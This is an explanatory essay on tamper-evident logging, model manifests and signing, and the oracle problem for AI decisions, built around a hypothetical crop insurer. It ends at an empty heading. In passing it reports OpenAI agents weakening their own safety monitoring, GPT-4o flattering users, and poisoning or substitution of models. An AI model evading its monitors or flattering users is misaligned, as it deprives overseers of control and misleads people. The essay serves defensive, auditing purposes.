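# Tamper-evident records of AI decisions and the problem of false inputs

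## What a tamper-evident record of an AI decision says, and what it leaves open

A tamper-evident record lets anyone who checks it detect later changes, but does not prevent them. Researchers and companies now build such records of AI decisions, showing which model ran, what it received and what it returned. The records are usually meant to support a deployment claim, which is a statement about an AI system in use, such as "model version M made every decision this season". The prover makes the claim, and the verifier checks it without having to trust the prover.

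Interest in these records comes partly from law. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events, from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the article does not specify which records would settle any particular claim. Even a company that logs everything may therefore lack the records it needs to answer a question from a regulator or customer.

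### Hashes, commitments, signatures and attestations

A hash function is a program that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash (64 characters in the common SHA-256). The same file always produces the same hash. If a weather station records "Station 7, 21 April, 04:00, +1.5 °C" and someone later changes the plus to a minus, the new file will produce a very different hash. Anyone who kept the first hash can tell that the file has changed, even without a copy of the original.

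A commitment is a published value that binds someone to a hidden file or number. The station's owner could publish the hash of that line at dawn and reveal the line a month later. Readers would then hash the revealed line, and if the result matched the published hash, they would know that the owner had not changed the reading in the meantime. Only a few hundred temperatures are plausible for an April night, however, so a reader could hash them all and find the match early. To prevent this, the owner adds a long random number to the line before hashing it, and later reveals both.

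A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a value from the secret key and the data, and anyone with the public key can check that the value matches the data. If it does, someone with the secret key signed exactly this data. The check doesn't establish that the signer was the key's rightful holder or that the data is correct.

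An attestation is a signed statement, usually made by hardware, about which software and data a machine loaded. Many processors now contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part that isolates a program even from the operating system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what cryptography and AI can do for each other, describes a TEE's attestation as signed evidence that binds a program's output to its code. A remote verifier can then compare the hash of the attested code with the hash of the program that the prover promised to run.

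### A frost insurer and its claim

When a farmer reports frost to a hypothetical crop insurer, the insurer's AI system uses the farmer's photographs and a nearby weather station's temperature readings to estimate how much of the crop the frost destroyed, and pays up to €4,000 per claim. At the end of the season, the insurer states that one audited model version decided all 10,000 claims from genuine data, and that nobody altered a result. That statement covers up to €40 million in payments. The verifier might be a regulator, a reinsurer or a farmers' association.

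Nobody can check the insurer's sentence as it stands. Zhao calls a claim auditable only when it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. Zhao's main example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The checkable version of that claim covers only emails with attachments, sent to outside addresses in March, under version 3 of a named policy. The insurer's sentence gives a season and a number of claims, but it leaves out what "genuine" means and who wrote the records.

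Zhao's scheme deliberately makes a statement about "every" action easier to contradict than to support. A single authenticated exception contradicts it, while support requires evidence that the records captured every action and that each one conforms. If the evidence does neither, the verdict is undecidable. An authenticated record that one farmer's claim went through an older model version would contradict the insurer's statement, even if the other 9,999 files were correct.

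The insurer's sentence packs together six questions:

1. **Which system was it?** "Model version M" has to pick out one fixed set of files and settings, rather than whatever the insurer happens to call M this month.
2. **Has the record changed since?** Someone may have edited a temperature or a payout after the decision.
3. **Did that system produce the output?** The log may name M while a cheaper model, or an employee, set the amount.
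4. **Where did the input come from?** This is a question of provenance, the record of where data, a model or an output came from and what people or programs did to it on the way.
5. **Was the input true?** The station may really have sent −3.5 °C on a night when the air stood at +1.5 °C.
6. **Is the record complete?** The insurer may have left 300 awkward claims out of the log.

A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, aims to ensure that no party can modify, delete or reorder entries without detection, but it explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. Its guarantee covers only events that reach the recorder, and some may never reach it. If an insurer dropped 300 claims before logging the other 9,700, the log would show no sign of tampering.

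None of the six questions covers whether M is good at estimating frost damage. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which uses attestation for a different kind of decision, warns that a badly trained model applied consistently will give results that are attestable but poor. If the insurer's word "audited" is meant to imply that M is accurate, the insurer needs other evidence for that. The six questions also do not cover whether a recorded decision to pay led to a payment. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for evidence about single AI decisions, keeps separate records for the decision, the resulting instruction, the action, and the state observed afterwards, because an auditor cannot infer the other three from the first.

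### One forged temperature

The air at Station 7 never fell below +1.5 °C on the night of 21 April, and there was no frost. Somebody makes the station report −3.5 °C, perhaps by packing ice around the thermometer (a weather sensor in Paris is a real case of suspected interference) or by using a stolen copy of the station's secret key. A farmer whose blossom has browned from disease sends in photographs. Model M processes the reported temperature and the photographs, estimates 80% damage and awards €3,200. The verifier reviews the file months later.

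| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Station's signature on the reading | Valid: the holder of Station 7's key approved "−3.5 °C" |
| Hash of the reading against the log | Match: nobody changed the reading after the insurer logged it |
| Attestation from the processor | Valid: the machine loaded model version M and this input |
| Insurer's signature on the decision | Valid: the holder of the insurer's key approved a payment of €3,200 |

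Every check passes, but the decision is wrong by €3,200. Running M again on the same file would at best reproduce the same amount. The cryptography has worked correctly, but each check only compares one piece of data with another, so none can detect that the data doesn't match the orchard.

Designers of these systems concede the point. Abak writes that a producer with a valid signing key can issue a well-formed, correctly signed false report, and his list of what each layer of evidence establishes marks real-world truth as "Not established by AIREP". Allen and colleagues note that a program can prove it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but that such a proof doesn't show it really rained in New York. They add that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data. That is a fair reason to accept figures from a national weather service, but a much weaker reason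 to accept them from a thermometer in the claimant's own orchard.

The record still has some use here because it preserves the false reading. If a neighboring station turns out to have measured +1.6 °C that night, the insurer cannot replace the −3.5 °C with something more plausible without detection, and an investigator can use the signature to trace the dated reading to one station and one key. However, the verifier will only learn that the reading was false if somebody investigates.

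### The oracle problem

Blockchain developers have worked on the same problem since 2011. A blockchain is a shared log of transactions that many computers, called nodes, keep in agreement so that no single party can rewrite it. Some blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs that move money when set conditions hold. An oracle is a service that brings outside facts into a blockchain. The oracle problem is that a blockchain can keep outside data unaltered but cannot verify that the data was true when it arrived.

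The problem of false inputs goes back to *Contract*, a wiki page about Bitcoin. In it, the early Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn imagined an old man who wants his grandson to inherit when the grandson turns eighteen or when the man dies, whichever comes first. Bitcoin can handle the birthday because transactions can carry a date. For the death, Hearn wrote, Bitcoin nodes "cannot measure arbitrary conditions", so the family must rely on an oracle, which he defined as a server with a pair of keys that signs a transaction when a given expression turns out to be true. The old man locks the money so that spending it takes both the grandson's signature and the oracle's. He also puts in the lock the hash of an expression meaning "John Smith, born on 2 January 1950, has died". When the man dies, the grandson sends the expression to the oracle, which checks that it matches the hash, looks into whether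 the man is dead, and signs if he is. Nodes can then verify both signatures, but they have no way to verify the death.

The small programs attached to Bitcoin payments were deliberately limited to computing from what the transaction contains, so they cannot query outside servers. *Before Ethereum* (Caldarelli, 2023), a history based on interviews with early developers, dates Hearn's remark to 25 July 2011. It also reports that Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, feared that nodes looking up an outside fact might receive different answers, which would split the single agreed log in two.

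Hearn saw that the oracle itself needed checking. As a partial remedy, he suggested that people send it test requests tied to nonexistent transactions, which the oracle could not distinguish from real requests. He left open how to test it on an event that has not happened yet, such as a death. He never built an oracle. The first official working one, Reality Keys, opened in early 2014. *From Reality Keys to Oraclize* (Caldarelli, 2023) reports that it answered yes-or-no questions and that its team at first looked up the answers by hand.

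Gavin Andresen, another early Bitcoin developer, was uneasy about relying on outside data. "That's cheating, though, isn't it?" he wrote in 2014, before conceding that all the really interesting contracts he could think of needed it. Ethereum (2014), the project then building a blockchain for general-purpose programs, made a more practical argument on its blog, that a small group of oracles can agree on the result of a web request far more easily than an entire blockchain can.

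*Understanding the Blockchain Oracle Problem* (Caldarelli, 2020) traces the name "oracle problem" to a Reddit user, Dalovindj, who was worried about gambling and crowdfunding on Bitcoin and wrote, "I think of it as 'The Oracle Problem'". Software testers had already used the phrase for a related problem, the lack of any automatic way to decide whether a program's output is right. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (Caldarelli and Ornaghi, 2025) recounts that Alan Turing introduced the word "oracle" to computing in 1939, for an imaginary machine that could put questions to a black box. Turing's model assumed that the box's answers were correct. *The Oracle Problem*, the slides of a QCon London talk, illustrates the practical difficulty with a bet. Two people wager £500 on the Brexit vote and put the money in a box. When they pay in, they need a guarantee that the box will later pay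 the winner.

Caldarelli's 2020 review, drawing on the Bitcoin educator Andreas Antonopoulos, describes two ways an oracle can fail. It may faithfully pass on false data, or the data may be true but the oracle malfunctions or someone tampers with it. In the insurer's case, ice on the thermometer is an example of the first failure, and a corrupted link between the station and the model is an example of the second. Encryption and signatures protect well against the second.

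To guard against false inputs, developers have tried secure hardware, groups of independent reporters, and reporters who lose money if they lie. *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025), a review of these attempts, finds that all of them are only partial solutions. It describes the problem as epistemological rather than purely technical, because a cryptographic proof can show that nobody altered the data in delivery but not that the data was true.

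### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI model, like one of Bitcoin's small programs, computes from what somebody gives it. This is true even of a model that can search the web, because somebody wrote the pages it retrieves. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) borrows the term "oracle" for any source outside the machine that a computation's result can depend on, such as a person's verdict, a laboratory test or a web page. It examines when a prover can show that the output of such a computation is correct while revealing nothing else, which cryptographers call a zero-knowledge proof. The paper's positive result is that the prover can do this for every such computation, provided that the oracle signs each answer and the hash function is sound. The signature shows who gave the answer, but not whether the answer was right.

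A more capable model does not solve the problem of false inputs. The 2025 review acknowledges that AI can spot anomalies and weigh sources against each other, but concludes that it remains a filter on inputs it cannot itself verify. In the frost case, M might well detect that −3.5 °C is inconsistent with the mild readings from five neighboring stations, but it would then be relying on those five readings, which it also cannot verify.

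The comparison is weaker on motive. Hearn's oracle is a stranger to the family, and he designed it never to see the locked money so that it cannot hold the grandson to ransom. Many nodes keep the log. The insurer, by contrast, owns the model, writes the log, picks the weather station and receives the photographs. It cannot forge a reading from Station 7 without the station's secret key, but if it runs the station itself, it holds that key too. It can then sign +1.5 °C on a night of real frost and save up to €4,000 on each affected claim, and all the checks in the table above still pass. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) states that a log that runs within the operator's own domain may give evidence of tampering, but does not by itself remove the need to trust the operator. That is why Zhao insists on naming who writes each record. In the email example, the agent, the server that grants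 permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail write separate records, and the finding on a given email depends on those records agreeing.

Supply chains offer one close precedent for this problem on blockchains. A company that traces its own products on a blockchain controls the data and also hires or runs the oracle. Caldarelli (2022), in *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications*, sees no reason to presume that such data is reliable, since a firm is unlikely to record that its product has an embarrassing origin. He studied a northern Italian dairy cooperative whose cheeses counterfeiters were copying. In response, the cooperative registered only products whose origin had already been confirmed by an outside certification body over which it had no authority. This shifted trust to a party with less to gain from false data, though Caldarelli acknowledges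 that the certifier could still supply wrong data. The equivalent for an insurer would be to use temperatures from a weather service that it doesn't own and whose pay doesn't depend on the results.

AI also adds a source of error that Hearn's inheritance contract lacks. Once the oracle has reported a death, the contract has nothing left to interpret. M has to classify brown blossom in a photograph as frost damage or disease, and it can get this wrong even when every input is true. But an insurer can reopen a claim and correct it, provided the record shows which of the 10,000 decisions relied on Station 7, whereas a blockchain payment is generally irreversible.

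## Naming the AI system so that a claim stays attached to it

A verifier can check the statement "model version M made every decision" only if "M" refers to one specific system. The name of a hosted AI system, which runs on a company's servers and is used over a network, usually doesn't. Each answer depends on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before each user's message), the documents the system can search, the filters that block some requests, the tools the model can call, and the software and hardware that run everything. The company can replace any of these without changing the name.

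In conventional software, a claim usually stays attached to the version it describes. A security warning about a program lists the affected release numbers, and an auditor of a device's built-in software records the hash of the file. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that AI evaluators still attach findings to names, but without the fixed files that made this safe for conventional software.

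### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis call the step from a name to one particular configuration a resolution. A name has referential stability in a given context, such as a period, a country or a group of users, if it leads to the same configuration every time anyone in that context uses it. A claim is bound if the name it relies on is stable throughout the context in which people will use the claim, and unbound otherwise. A claim also becomes unbound if the name no longer leads to any configuration, for instance because the provider has retired the model.

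Suppose an auditor tests the insurer's system in early April and finds its damage estimates accurate. On 20 April the insurer rewrites part of the system prompt but still calls the system M. The auditor's finding was bound for the first weeks of April, but it is unbound for the season as a whole because M now refers to two configurations. The finding may still be true of the new one, but nobody can tell from the name.

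In April 2025, the name GPT-4o covered at least three configurations within a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out a retrained version in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, so two users could get different models on the same day. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their results still held.

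The second case concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late December 2025, reports said it could generate sexualised images of minors, and a month later the European Commission announced a formal investigation in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). By then the system had changed. The social network X, which offers Grok, first restricted the image tool to paying subscribers and then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. If an investigator had tried the same requests in February and been refused, the refusals would have revealed little about the system that answered them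 in December.

### A test of OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

OpenAI has offered developers a more specific label than the model name. Responses from one of its older interfaces include a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. The guide says OpenAI may update the infrastructure's numerical configuration "a few times a year".

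Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in batches of 100, always with the same prompt and settings, from one account at one IP address, so that any variation had to come from OpenAI's side. They counted the distinct values for each name, which would be one if the name were perfectly stable, and calculated how often the most common value appeared.

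| Model name requested | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The four names that end in a date are supposed to refer to frozen snapshots, and researchers widely treat them that way, but even the most stable of them returned 37 values.

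These numbers show that the field is not a stable reference, but they don't show that OpenAI changed the weights of its dated snapshots. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, but they counted labels rather than differences in the answers. Many of the 223 values may reflect only a different type of server. The field does carry some information. The name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot, as one would expect if OpenAI was routing the general name to that snapshot, while the May and November snapshots shared no values with any other name. But OpenAI does not publish what each value stands for, so an outsider cannot separate trivial changes from important ones. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer Responses interface.

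### Building a manifest

Instead of trusting a provider's label, a verifier can ask for one computed from the system's contents. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every component that can affect an answer.
2. Hash each component.
3. Put the list and the hashes into one file, called a manifest, and sign it.
4. Publish the manifest before the system makes its first decision.
5. Issue a new manifest whenever a component changes, and write the current manifest's hash into every decision record.

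The insurer's manifest might look like this, with each hash cut to its first eight characters:

| M, manifest 7, in force from 2 April | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The damage-estimation model | 9f2c41ab |
| Image code | Cropping and resizing of farmers' photographs | 03be77d2 |
| System prompt | Instructions for estimating damage | c81a5e90 |
| Reference documents | Payout tables for each crop | 5d60f3b7 |
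| Tools | Program that fetches station readings | e2947c1c |
| Filter | Rules that send suspicious claims to an employee | 71d8a06f |
| Settings | Randomness and maximum answer length | b40c92e5 |
| Serving software | Programs and libraries that run the model | 2ae3185d |

When the insurer rewrites its prompt on 20 April, one row of the manifest changes, and so does the hash of the whole manifest. The decision about Station 7's false reading on 21 April will then carry the hash of manifest 8, while the auditor tested manifest 7, so the insurer can no longer be vague about what "M" means. If "M" means manifest 7, the insurer's claim about the whole season is false. If "M" means both, the auditor's finding covers only part of the season, and the insurer needs a second test or an argument that the edit didn't matter.

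The insurer does not have to reveal its model or prompt to the public. The auditor can receive the files in private, hash them and compare the results with the published list. Short components that an outsider could guess, such as the settings, need a random number added before hashing, as the temperature reading did.

This assumes that the insurer holds the files. If it uses a model hosted by another company, it cannot hash the weights, and the first row of its manifest will contain only a name. The rest of the manifest would still be useful, but unless the provider published its own manifest, the claim could end up attached to a different model if the provider changed the weights and kept the name.

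### How far model signing has spread

A standard format for such manifests already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that lists every file in a model release with its hash and carries one signature over the whole list. The list can include configuration files and datasets as well as weights. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source software security, and engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer wrote the introduction. A publisher can sign with its own key or use Sigstore, a free service that records the signature in a public log. Sigstore ties a short-lived key to an existing online identity, so the publisher has no long-term secret key to lose.

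Several large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs the released versions of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced the same for its Command models. NVIDIA also uses the format for "agent skills", folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*.

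It is less clear how common signing is across all published models. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed edits in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. That count predates the OpenSSF format and covers only signatures on individual edits, so it is a poor guide to how common signing is in 2026.

A signature also does nothing unless somebody checks it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, writes that publishers do sign their models but that checking when a server loads a model "remains manual". In KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models, the default component downloads whatever the storage site returns and passes it to the server. Checking need not slow delivery much. Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140 GB model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, although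 hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%. He has proposed built-in checks to the KServe developers, who were still reviewing them when he wrote.

His proposal also addresses a weakness of relying on signatures alone. An attacker who controls the storage site can substitute an older model that the same publisher signed, and the signature will pass. If version 3 of the insurer's model had a known fault, the insurer's valid signature would not prevent someone from loading that version again. The server has to check for a specific hash or version as well as a trusted signer.

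Many people run a model file that the original developer never signed. To fit a large model onto an ordinary computer, they use a quantized copy, which stores each weight with less precision, often in about 4 bits instead of 16. A third party usually makes this copy. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in a common format for quantized copies. None recorded all the details an outsider would need to rebuild the copy from the original and get exactly the same file.

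Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, and the published information was enough for only one. Poor record-keeping explains most of the failures. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and a list of the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a standard PC processor. An insurer that runs a quantized copy of a model can still hash and sign that copy, but it cannot rely on an audit of the original unless somebody can show that the copy came from it.

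### Choosing what to include

A manifest that covers only the weights misses other changes that can affect the system's output. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks through templates, the files that arrange a user's message before it reaches the model, which publishers often leave outside the signature. Signing the entire release and checking all of it when the model runs would stop these attacks. Well-intentioned changes can also cause problems if the manifest doesn't cover them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models processed images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the insurer fixed a similar fault in its image code, every damage estimate could change while the weights stayed the same.

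A manifest that covers everything has the opposite problem, because any change to a listed part creates a new system. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by improving the software that runs it, and reported that the weights had not changed. Under a manifest with a row for serving software, that would count as a new system. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting changed the bytes of a quantized model, but a standard measure of how well it predicted text moved by only 0.06%, too little to distinguish from zero. If the insurer's reference documents included a list of crop prices that it updated each morning, it would issue a new manifest every day, and the auditor's finding would stay attached to the current manifest for only one day.

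Whether two models count as "the same model" therefore depends on the claim. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) define a model's identity as its family and size, and treat a version with lower numerical precision as a variant of the same model. That definition works for catching a provider that charges for a large model and serves a small one. The insurer's farmers need a stricter one, because a lower-precision copy might estimate 75% damage where the original estimated 80%.

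The insurer could keep the manifest manageable by moving the daily prices out of it and logging their hash with each decision, as it does with temperatures and photographs. For the remaining rows, it could agree with the verifier on which changes require a new audit and which require only a rerun of a fixed set of test claims. They should settle this before the season starts, because afterwards the insurer will be tempted to call every change minor. Zhao gives the same reason for fixing the terms of any claim in advance. Even an honest provider can misjudge a change, as OpenAI did when it left the April 2025 update unannounced because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It is safer to record small changes and argue later about whether they mattered than to leave them out.

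### What a matching hash does not establish

If the hash of a file matches the manifest, the file is the one the insurer listed. The manifest identifies the system that the auditor's accuracy tests apply to, but it doesn't replace those tests. The listed model may even have been sabotaged. Liu and Tsai point out that if someone plants a hidden fault in the original weights and then quantizes them honestly, an outsider who rebuilds the quantized copy will get a match.

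The match also doesn't show that the listed model is the one answering. The insurer could publish manifest 7, show the auditor the right files, and send farmers' claims to a cheaper model while writing manifest 7's hash into every record. The wrong model can also run without the insurer intending it, because Kliukovkin's check runs only once, when the model loads, and another program with access to the same storage could alter the files afterwards. To connect the manifest to a particular decision, the verifier needs evidence from the computation, such as a hardware attestation, or from the outputs, which sometimes reveal a substituted model.

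## Keeping a log of decisions in which later changes show

Suppose the insurer regrets paying €3,200 on the Station 7 claim and, in July, changes the record to €800. The record carries the hash of manifest 8 and the insurer's signature, but these don't prevent this, because the insurer can sign the new version with the same key. The change can be detected only if someone outside the insurer kept the original record or a value that depends on it. If the insurer builds its log in the right way, that value can be a single 32-byte hash that covers all 10,000 of the season's decisions.

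The EU's AI Act requires logs, but Article 12 doesn't require that changes to them be detectable. The logs should cover a high-risk system's whole lifetime, according to Recital 71 (reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). Providers must also keep the logs, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) adds that their records must cover model versions and the origins of datasets. The EU postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) notes. The only types of insurance Annex III lists are life and health, so the crop insurer probably has no such duty. It would keep a tamper-evident log to convince reinsurers and farmers that its records haven't been altered.

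### Chaining the records

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, wanted to prove when a document existed without having to trust the company that stamped it. Their method is now known as a hash chain:

1. Hash the first record.
2. Join that hash to the second record, and hash the two together.
3. Join the result to the third record, hash again, and continue in the same way.

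In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ), where rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The latest hash depends on every record so far, so if the insurer edits record 500, h₅₀₀ and every hash after it change.

The insurer can recompute those later hashes, so the chain is useful only if an outsider has kept one of them. The company Surety has used the method since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). It gives outsiders a copy by publishing a weekly summary hash in *The New York Times*, as Surety's *Our Technology* explains. To rewrite an old record unnoticed, Surety would have to replace the copies of the newspaper in every library.

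Someone can also remove entries from the end of a chain without breaking it. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, includes a chained log whose built-in check detects edited or reordered entries but accepts a shortened or even empty log. The insurer could drop the last 300 claims of the season and the remaining chain would still be valid, though an outsider who held the final hash would notice the removal.

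Hash chains are unwieldy when a verifier wants to check only one record, because the insurer has to supply everything added after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that this could mean sending 800 MB for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their tree-based design needed 3 KB.

### Merkle trees and the two proofs

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines hashes in pairs until one remains. For a log of eight decisions, the insurer hashes each decision to get h1 to h8. It then hashes h1 with h2 to get h12, h3 with h4 to get h34, and so on. It pairs those hashes in the same way to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes these two together to get the root, which depends on all eight decisions.

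An **inclusion proof** shows that a particular decision is in the log. To prove it for decision 3, the insurer sends the verifier h4, h12 and h5678:

| Step | Verifier combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision 3 itself | h3 |
| 2 | h3 with h4 | h34 |
| 3 | h12 with h34 | h1234 |
| 4 | h1234 with h5678 | The root |

If the result equals the root that the verifier already holds, decision 3 is in the log exactly as the verifier has it. The proof takes three hashes because reducing eight decisions to one root takes three rounds. Ten thousand decisions take 14 rounds, so the proof needs at most 14 hashes of 32 bytes, or 448 bytes. Doubling the log adds only one hash.

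A **consistency proof** shows that a new log extends an old one without changing it. Suppose the log held six decisions on Monday, when the verifier saved the root, and eight on Tuesday. The insurer sends h1234, h56 and h78. The verifier hashes h1234 with h56, which should give Monday's root. The verifier then hashes h56 with h78 and hashes h1234 with the result, which should give Tuesday's root. If both roots match, the first six decisions are the same in both logs, because h1234 and h56 go into both calculations. If the insurer had edited decision 3 overnight, h1234 would have changed, and no single value of h1234 would produce both roots. For 10,000 decisions, this proof needs at most 15 hashes.

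Crosby and Wallach built these two proofs into a system in which nobody has to trust the log's keeper. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. They stressed that somebody has to ask for the proofs, because a keeper who knows that nobody will audit an entry can change it without being caught.

The best-known use of such logs is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes its tree as essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's. The logs let a website's owner search for certificates that the owner never requested, though they cannot stop a certification company from issuing one to an impostor. The log also puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that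 nobody can pass off a pair from inside the tree as an entry.

Developers of AI logs have adopted these methods nearly unchanged. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which proposes receipts for AI decisions, acknowledges that Merkle proofs and tamper-evident logging come from earlier work. Most open questions are about what to log and who else keeps a copy of the root.

### What each entry should hold

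For the Station 7 claim, the insurer could log the following:

| Field | Content on 21 April |
|---|---|
| Time | When M returned its estimate |
| Manifest hash | Manifest 8 |
| Input hashes | The signed temperature reading and each photograph |
| Output hash | "80% damage, €3,200" |
| Human change | None, or the number of the entry being corrected, with the employee's name and reason |

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a similar record for every answer a model gives, and adds the device's identity and the numerical precision of the weights. Both additions would help if the insurer ran M on several machines.

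The insurer itself supplies the time, so an outside timestamp on the root is better evidence. In *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' actions against signed permissions, an external service timestamps the root of each batch of records. Its designers plan to move to "qualified" timestamps, which EU law presumes to be sound.

The insurer should hash the photographs when they arrive and again after its software crops and resizes them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* recommends both hashes for grant applications, because the system it describes strips hidden text from each file before the model reads it. With only the second hash, an applicant could not tell whether the software had removed something important.

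If an employee lowers a payout, the change should go into a new entry that points to the old one. The grant design likewise keeps the human panel's decision separate from the model's scores and logs disagreements between them. Standards for such entries are at an early stage. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. One proposes a general format for agents' audit trails, and the other covers approvals, declined actions, and actions an agent carried out.

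An append-only log conflicts with a farmer's right to have personal data deleted, which is one reason to log hashes instead of files. As with the weather station's reading, the insurer should add a random number to each input before hashing, and keep the input and the number outside the log. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, rejected plain hashes of email addresses for the same reason. If the insurer later deletes the input and the random number, the remaining hash reveals nothing about the farmer, but nobody can check the decision any more.

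The log should also be stored where the AI system it covers cannot access it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

### Two logs for two audiences

Proofs about a log don't help if the insurer keeps two. It could show the farmer one in which the Station 7 claim paid €800 and its reinsurer another in which the same claim paid €3,200, then collect reinsurance on money it never paid. Both logs would have valid roots and pass every inclusion and consistency check. Laurie and colleagues concede that Certificate Transparency has this weakness, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

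The farmer and the reinsurer could expose the fraud by comparing roots, but they may never meet. A witness, an independent party that stores the latest root it has seen from a log, does the comparing for them. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new root with a consistency proof, and the witness adds its signature only if the proof is valid. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, users check that enough witnesses have signed a root before they rely on an inclusion proof.

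For a public log of encryption keys, Valsorda required signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two such pairs share at least one witness, so to get both of its logs approved, the insurer would need that witness to sign two conflicting roots, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If one witness might collude with the insurer, requiring three signatures out of four would be safer, because any two groups of three would share at least two witnesses.

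Witnessing takes few resources because each witness needs to store only one root per log. Volunteers run witnesses for free, and Valsorda found that waiting for their signatures added less than a second. However, a witness never examines the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of device software, where a witness could not tell whether the software was legitimate. A witness to the insurer's log would receive no information about the farmers, but it would also sign the log if the temperatures in it were false.

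The public network is still small. Transparency.dev reports 15 dedicated witness devices, held by trusted custodians and backed by a single team at Google. In April 2026, Google was offering its own witnesses only for development and pre-release testing, and was still preparing one for production use. The insurer does not need to wait for it, because Mih (2026), in a draft standard for logs that organisations keep themselves, allows any party other than the operator to serve as a witness. The reinsurer, the farmers' association and the regulator would be natural choices, since they have different interests and are unlikely to collude.

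Witnesses protect only what the insurer has already submitted to them. If the insurer sends a root every evening, it can rewrite each day's decisions until it sends that day's root.

### Putting the root on a blockchain

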